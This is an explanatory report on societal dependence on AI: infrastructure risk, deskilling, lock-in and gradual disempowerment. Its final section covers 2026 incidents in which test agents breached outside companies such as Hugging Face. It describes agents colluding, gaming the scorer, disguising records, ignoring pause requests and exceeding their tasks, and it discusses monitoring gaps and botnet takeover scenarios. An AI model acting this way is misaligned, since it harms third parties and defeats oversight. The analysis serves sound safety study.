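AI needs electricity, water to cool many of its data centres, and networks to reach its users. According to the American Security Project, a medium-sized data centre uses about 416 million litres of water a year for cooling, and a larger one may use up to 19 million litres a day. If power and water companies come to depend on AI, a failure on either side can cause the other to fail.

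Suppose a storm cuts the power to a town and its data centre, and the data centre's generators have fuel for two days. The grid company plans its repairs with AI that runs in that data centre. If the repairs take more than two days, the AI goes down while engineers still need it. They then work more slowly, so both the town and the data centre are without power for longer.

Failures could spread to other industries in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the European body that monitors risks to the financial system, gives the example of an AI failure in a power grid or telephone network. Such a failure could stop digital payments and trading, and quickly cause a financial crisis.

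*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that services may fail at the same time because they share a cause, without one bringing down another. In July 2024 airlines and hospitals failed together because both used CrowdStrike, and separating their networks would not have prevented either failure. The paper adds that even a widespread failure would not by itself threaten humanity's survival, since the outcome depends on how long the failure lasts and what alternatives people have.

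The loop between AI and the grid mostly doesn't exist yet. The AI known to be in grid control rooms mainly advises staff, who can still restore power without it. Water companies can also run their systems manually. When attackers linked to Iran disabled control equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the authority switched to manual operation. The loop becomes dangerous if companies can no longer operate manually.

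Some American groups want the government to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, each with a responsible federal agency. The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres the 17th, under CISA, with national standards for physical security and cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a broader proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would also include frontier models and specialised hardware. Supporters say the designation would give the industry access to federal help. But other departments, such as Commerce and the Treasury, already have a large part in AI policy and may not want CISA to lead.

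The broader version fits the problem better. Guards, generators and duplicate data centres would protect against a storm or a drone, but if both data centres ran the same flawed model, they would make the same mistake. Designation would make a particular agency responsible for finding out how many organisations rely on one model, but it would not reduce that number.

### Are a few large suppliers safer than many weak ones?

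A large AI company can afford security specialists, extensive testing and staff to watch for problems overnight, which small suppliers probably can't. If the large company's model is much less likely to fail than theirs, organisations might be safer sharing it, even though they could then all fail at the same time.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a related case for using one algorithm throughout a field, mainly in hiring. Critics fear that if every employer used the same algorithm, the people it rejected would never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whichever algorithms the employers use. That reply doesn't apply to the utilities, because the number that fail in a year isn't fixed. They also argue that a single algorithm makes problems easier to trace and correct, and this does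 apply to utilities. If a flaw shows up at one water company, the supplier may be able to fix it for the other 99 within a day.

Organisations that use the same AI system can share a flaw. If the flaw only causes trouble under local conditions, such as a stuck sensor, they are unlikely to all fail at the same time. But a cold spell or a bad update could trigger it everywhere at once.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that using several algorithms has an advantage over using one of equal quality, because different algorithms bring different information. They suggest that a single system could combine the algorithms and do at least as well, but they doubt whether this is practical. The Colombian test gives reason for doubt, at least about simple voting, because a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

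The table uses the example of the hundred utilities to test the argument for large suppliers with numbers. It assumes that a flaw in a shared model stops every utility that uses the model, and that separate systems or models fail independently.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that 50 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems, each with a 1% risk | 1 | 0.000008% | Practically zero |
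| One shared model with a 1% risk | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Four models, each with a 1% risk and 25 utilities | 1 | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| 100 separate but weak systems, each with a 5% risk | 5 | 2.8% | Practically zero |
| One shared and safer model with a 0.1% risk | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If small suppliers are unreliable enough, sharing one large supplier makes even a failure of ten or more utilities less likely. When separate systems each have a 5 per cent risk of failing in a year, ten or more fail in 2.8 per cent of years, compared with 0.1 per cent for the safer shared model. But only sharing creates a realistic chance of losing half the utilities at once. Using four suppliers instead of one makes a failure of ten or more utilities more likely, because any of four models could go wrong, but it makes a failure of fifty or more much rarer.

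The choice therefore depends on how much worse it is for utilities to fail together. Suppose a utility that fails alone loses only $1 million because its neighbours help. A hundred separate systems, each with a 1 per cent risk of failure a year, have an expected loss of $1 million a year. The safer shared model fails once in a thousand years on average, so at the same cost per utility its expected loss is $100,000 a year. It loses this advantage if each utility loses more than ten times as much when they all fail together. That is unlikely if every utility can run its pumps by hand for a few days, but it could easily happen if none of them can.

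## Can a society lose the ability to manage without AI?

Whether utilities can still run their pumps by hand in twenty years depends on many small decisions about staff, training and equipment. Most of these look sensible at the time because AI saves money and often improves service.

### How dependence grows

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Results like these give hospitals a strong reason to adopt AI.

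Suppose a screening unit with 18 radiologists adopts a similar system. The radiologists first lose practice, because the AI marks the suspicious areas and they rarely search an unmarked scan. Checking then becomes routine approval. In her first month, a radiologist who disagreed with the AI wrote a paragraph explaining why. Three years later, because her disagreements have usually turned out to be wrong, she clicks "agree" within seconds.

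With 44 per cent less reading to do, the unit needs only about ten radiologists. The managers don't sack anyone, but they don't replace the eight who retire, and those eight had the most experience of working without AI. Young doctors see few vacancies and choose other specialities. The managers also redesign the service around the AI. They invite more women each week, promise results in two days, and connect the AI's scores to the booking system. By now the unit can't return to the old way of working, because it has no rota for double reading and the booking system rejects any scan without a score.

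If the AI then goes down, ten radiologists would have to do the work of 18 or more. They could read each scan once instead of twice, which might prevent a backlog but would probably miss some cancers. Training enough radiologists to resume double reading would take years.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers saw human operators as unreliable and tried to replace them with automation. But the operators were left with every task the engineers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation failed.

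Taking over an automated process is difficult for someone who has only been watching it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Manual skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may perform like a beginner. The veteran also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to do this.

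People also cannot watch effectively for rare faults. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd for managers to install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge those decisions.

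Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same could be true of AI. A radiologist who read scans unaided for twenty years may catch mistakes that her successor would miss, so a hospital's good results in its first few years with AI may not last.

She suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on training. A training budget also looks easiest to cut when operators rarely have to step in.

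### What the colonoscopy studies found

The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors later performed on days without it. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The margin of error on that fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

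The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them. If this explanation is right, the doctors lost a habit of attention, which may come back faster than a lost skill.

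AI may not explain the whole fall. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below their earlier rate without it. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered the rate on all days. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

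A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The trial counted colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

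| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with either a true fall to roughly 23 per cent or a slight improvement. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

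The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. That would be reassuring for a hospital that decides to give up AI, but less so for one whose AI fails without warning. Its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors, at least for the first few days.

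The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a third result, from Japan. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their work without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

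Sánchez's review treats skill loss as an early signal rather than an established effect, which seems right, though the review does not assess the Norwegian trial. All three studies also followed doctors who had learned to work without AI, so they can't show what happens to a generation that never learns to.

### Lock-in

An organisation may want to stop using an AI system and find that it can't afford to. Suppose a hospital could save $200,000 a year by moving to a better supplier. If the move costs $300,000, the hospital gets its money back in 18 months. But if it has connected the old system to its booking, billing and prescriptions, the move might cost $6 million and take 30 years to pay for itself. The hospital will probably stay, so the supplier can raise its prices.

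In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned of lock-in on a national scale. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and found that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the companies they examined as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

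The chairs compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to Smalley, the chairs warned that removing Chinese AI models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

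That forecast depends heavily on the comparison with telecoms. For AI, the chairs write that replacing products derived from a model "can take months of work". They expect tracing those products to be harder, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside something else without disclosing where it came from. Removing a model nationwide could therefore take years even if each replacement took months. But a company that knows where it uses a model, and has kept good tests for judging a new one, should be able to replace it faster than a phone company can replace the equipment on its masts.

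Open weights also give users some protection, since a Chinese developer can't switch off a copy that an American company runs on its own computers, though the developer can still change the terms for later versions. The chairs note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

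A company that replaced its Chinese model with an American one would be just as dependent on AI. The screening unit might manage to change suppliers in a few months, but it would still be short eight radiologists.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some researchers think this kind of dependence could endanger humanity as a whole. Most writing on AI and human extinction describes a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to withstand shocks until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

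The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, she thinks these present harms could contribute to a much larger catastrophe. She thinks this view could help reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about catastrophe.

The trigger can be fairly ordinary. Suppose a region can cope when up to 30 of its 100 utilities fail at once, because the others send engineers and equipment. A software flaw that stops 25 of them causes a week of manageable disruption. If ten years of lost skills lower that limit to 20, the same flaw causes a crisis. Investigators might blame the flaw, although it was no worse than before.

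The hardest part of the hypothesis to defend is that society could not recover. A region whose utilities have all stopped can usually get help from elsewhere. A permanent collapse would have to affect nearly every country and also destroy the knowledge or resources that people need to rebuild. Kasirzadeh gives a plausible account of how small harms could combine, but does not show that they would add up to a collapse that extreme.

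### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because these systems no longer depend on them. In this account, the process can happen without a trigger or an AI that seeks power.

The argument starts from the premise that these systems mostly serve people, although nothing guarantees that they will. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to provide it, mostly out of self-interest. The customer can usually pay because she also does work that somebody wants. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the arrangement is imperfect, and few people would dispute this modest premise.

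They then argue that people keep these systems in line deliberately, through voting, strikes and boycotts, and also simply by being needed. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more than voting, but that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

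Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough test of this argument, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. Several are repressive, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive at least a partial loss of the government's dependence on taxpayers.

The next premise is that people will lose both kinds of influence if AI does their work. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and people without wages have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and students stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, as the young doctors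 who avoided radiology did. The skill then becomes scarce, which makes the AI more necessary.

AI could also act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, online platforms already have an incentive to make their content addictive, and AI could find people's weaknesses faster. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one system spread to the others. Voters might demand laws to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use some of the profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

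Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the economy, culture and government all drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future. In the milder version, people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but decide very little. The researchers consider even this an enormous loss of human potential. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

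The argument depends most on the assumption that AI will replace people in nearly all kinds of work. If that happens, the rest of the argument becomes much more plausible, though not certain, because people might still own the companies, and governments could tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may struggle to oversee AI that works too fast and on too large a scale for them to follow, and that a government funded by taxes on AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They give no probability for the outcome. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

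### Electricity, computers and "normal technology"

Societies have become dependent on technology before. A modern hospital can't function for long without electricity, and very few of its staff could run it without computers, yet hardly anyone thinks society has lost control to the power grid. People responded to the danger of outages by building backup generators, training repair crews and writing safety standards.

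The comparison with electricity is a strong reply to the idea that dependence is bad in itself, but it works less well for fallback capacity. A hospital can buy a diesel generator and have it running within months, but the backup for an AI that reads scans is a group of radiologists, who take years to train. A second AI from another company might be cheaper, but it could make the same mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues also reject the comparison. In their view, earlier technologies either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both, so workers who lose one kind of job may not find another. The two sides probably disagree most about whether this is true.

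The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will follow the older pattern. They say that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society each happen at their own speed. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because organisations and regulators change slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect people and advanced AI to divide work between them, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

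The record so far partly supports them. Very few water companies use AI at scale, and the sepsis model at the University of Michigan performed badly with real patients. But most American hospitals were using predictive AI by 2024, so adoption is not slow everywhere. Slow adoption doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment either. It gives institutions more time to adapt, but it can also make a loss of skill harder to notice, because each year looks much like the last.

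The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and fight back through politics, protest or refusing to use the technology. Bainbridge knew of a small example, an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

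Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to weaken it. Jedlička is right that history is full of reversals, and a forecast that extends current trends for decades should allow for them. But resistance would not necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

### What would favour each side

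Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy could grow quickly while people lose influence over it. They also present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Fast growth or high wages in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

The observations in the table would tell the two sides apart better.

| What to watch | Would favour the warnings | Would favour "normal technology" |
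|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | Performance falls, and stays low after weeks of practice | Performance holds up or soon returns |
| Training | Employers stop training beginners in jobs that AI can do | Beginners still learn the work, with AI as an aid |
| Removing an AI system | Organisations try to remove one and fail | Organisations replace or drop systems within months |
| Dangerous fields | AI gains direct control within a few years | Direct control spreads over decades, with working backups |
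| Labour's share of income | A long fall, with no new kinds of work | Stays near 60 per cent as jobs change |
| Political resistance | Protective laws give way to competition | Laws and public pressure change how companies use AI |

No row is decisive on its own. For example, labour's share of income could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company might fail to remove a model because it manages its software badly.

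Researchers can already test how well people perform without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. A hospital could learn something similar by switching its AI off on a few randomly chosen days each month and recording the results. The test should include doctors who trained with AI from the start, because they will be the ones on duty in twenty years.

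## Could AI agents themselves become the attackers?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers while the agents' developers were testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and the known damage was small. In September the incidents led Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to warn that a large group of agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Many security specialists thought the warning was far-fetched.

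An AI agent attacking on its own would be an unfamiliar opponent for a hospital. A criminal wants money, so he sends a ransom note, and the police can try to arrest him. An agent might enter the hospital's records system only because it expects to find something useful for an unrelated task. It would send no note, and the hospital might never notice the intrusion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

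The most serious incident took place in July at Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

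OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

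These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could see why the agents chose this target. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

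The main attack began on 11 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customer data.

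The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and other agents passed some of these further down. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Agents also interfered with one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

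Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised actions in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. The examples were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But the disguises altered records that a human investigator would read, and the researchers could not rule out better-hidden cases.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 records to examine and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI reports that complex cheating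 became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training rewarded it, which partly explains how the behaviour arose.

### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to find out what the models were capable of. It later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's agent will behave. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and they could still have done damage.

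OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

People at OpenAI missed earlier signs as well. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system without realising how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents were in contact again by 8 July. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

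These mistakes support the critics who see the incident mainly as a failure of corporate oversight. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, so familiar defences still apply, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code and limiting what each set of credentials can access.

But better security may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger controls. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got through them using previously unknown flaws. A company that trained its agents to stop when a task was impossible would have less need of such barriers.

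### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Their prompts said they were in a simulation with no internet access. But according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

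TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that one model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and that a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

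The three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure counts only the break-ins Anthropic found, and it doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it had the chance, since many of the runs probably offered no route to one. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that in September the company disclosed a fourth case, which its search had missed, involving an early version of a Claude model.

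Anthropic blamed the incidents on its own security and two faults in the models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company described these faults as "motivated reasoning" (here, explaining away evidence that the target was real) and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to its staff and to records from outside the period when they occurred.

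Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models had something of an excuse, because they had been falsely told that everything was a simulation. In a separate incident, testers at Britain's AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). eSecurity Planet reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

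Meta and Google have confirmed incidents too, described in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Less serious misbehaviour is more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

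Some attributions to AI agents are still uncertain. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) describes two cases that researchers made public in September. In one, suspected OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki to help one another cheat. In the other, investigators blamed OpenAI agents for a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages, but RubyGems had not confirmed this.

### Why groups of agents can behave worse

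The July attack depended on agents influencing one another. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised messages began when agents that were supposed to work alone carried over habits from that training. Of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident, 93 per cent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, so agents were likely to be stuck on most of the tasks they discussed.

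Working together made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a long time, would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, though they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what they can do together.

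Contact with the group also changed some agents' goals. OpenAI reports that they stopped considering their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the others. Agents often failed to question goals that came from other agents. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up the budget for their own tasks and pressed them to join risky experiments.

Agents also sometimes restrained each other. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to, and some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data. The incident was not a controlled experiment, so we cannot tell from it how the same agents would have behaved separately.

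A group of agents can also be less safe than a single agent even if none of them misbehaves. People in a group tend to do less because somebody else might act, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". Groups of agents could have a similar problem.

Adding agents can make a check less reliable. Suppose a water company has one agent that checks a tank's level sensor on 90 per cent of evenings. The company replaces it with three agents, and each checks on only half of evenings because the other two might do it. If they decide independently, none of them checks on 12.5 per cent of evenings (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 10 per cent for the single agent.

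Hospitals guard against this by making one nurse responsible for counting the instruments after an operation. The water company could likewise make one of its three agents responsible for the sensor.

### "The entire internet"

*Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's warning on 12 September. The warning appeared in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and he also cites the Hugging Face incident.

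He accepts that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks an equally misaligned and more capable swarm (a large group of agents working together) could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

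Amodei presents this as a possibility, not a prediction. He gives a period of March to September 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will happen. The table compares what his scenario would require with what the agents managed in July.

| Requirement | July 2026 | Taking over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems at a few organisations | Very varied systems in every country |
| Lasting control | About two days in the main attack on Hugging Face | Long enough to survive repairs and police action |
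| Computing power | OpenAI supplied it | A supply that nobody can cut off |
| Defenders | Hugging Face responded within days, while OpenAI missed early signs | Companies and governments fail to respond in time |

### Could agents get into enough systems?

*The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026) quotes several security specialists on the first requirement. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, says that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies.

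In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, calls it "magical thinking" to conclude that because AI will be able to hack everything, it will control everything and therefore kill everyone. He takes the incidents seriously, but thinks people are using cybersecurity as an excuse to argue for doom. His objection applies only partly to Amodei, who warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, not extinction. But breaking into a company's computers does not by itself give an intruder control over the company's operations. For example, an intruder who can read a water company's email may have no way to reach the pumps.

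Other specialists reply that a swarm could do enormous damage without breaking into every system. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, tells Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, adds that a swarm doesn't have to be perfect if thousands of agents make good enough decisions at machine speed. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 shows how much disruption one supplier can cause, even by accident.

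Researchers have also shown that AI can help build attacks that spread by themselves. According to Sabin, a group at the company Calif used AI models to help make a program that could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and spread to their contacts. Because people directed the work and the program depended on a single service, the example supports Madduluri's point about widely used software much more than the idea of one swarm controlling every kind of system.

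Agents are also improving. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models could handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months and almost six times as long after a year. The best models have been improving faster than that. But going from one company to most of the internet is a much larger step than a sixfold increase in task length, so Amodei's claim depends on progress accelerating further or on a few breaches spreading very widely.

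### Could they keep control?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, told Johnson's readers more bluntly that the scenario is "not a credible warning" because it does not explain how the agents would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement.

Botnets are old, and police have experience dismantling them. DoNews reports that in March 2026 American authorities, working with Germany and Canada, acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The case supports Martin, because the authorities could find the botnets and act against them. But criminals had already infected those devices without a swarm of frontier agents.

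Those devices are attractive partly because people rarely update or think about them. A hospital's security team would probably notice if its patient records stopped working, but it might not notice a car park camera that was also sending traffic to someone else's website. A botnet of neglected devices could therefore last for some time, but it would not give its controller command of the hospital or the internet.

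Keeping hidden control of important systems is harder. Volt Typhoon managed it for years, but its human operators avoided unnecessary actions. The July agents were conspicuous and caused an outage at OpenAI before they reached Hugging Face. Irregular also found in tests that GPT-6 Astra was almost no better at evasion than its predecessor, even though its other hacking skills had improved sharply. On present evidence, lasting control seems to be one of the weakest parts of the scenario.

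### Where would the computing power come from?

Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run on ordinary computers across the internet. His reason is that the most capable models run on very expensive machines, which he describes as "functionally supercomputers" and which exist almost only in data centres.

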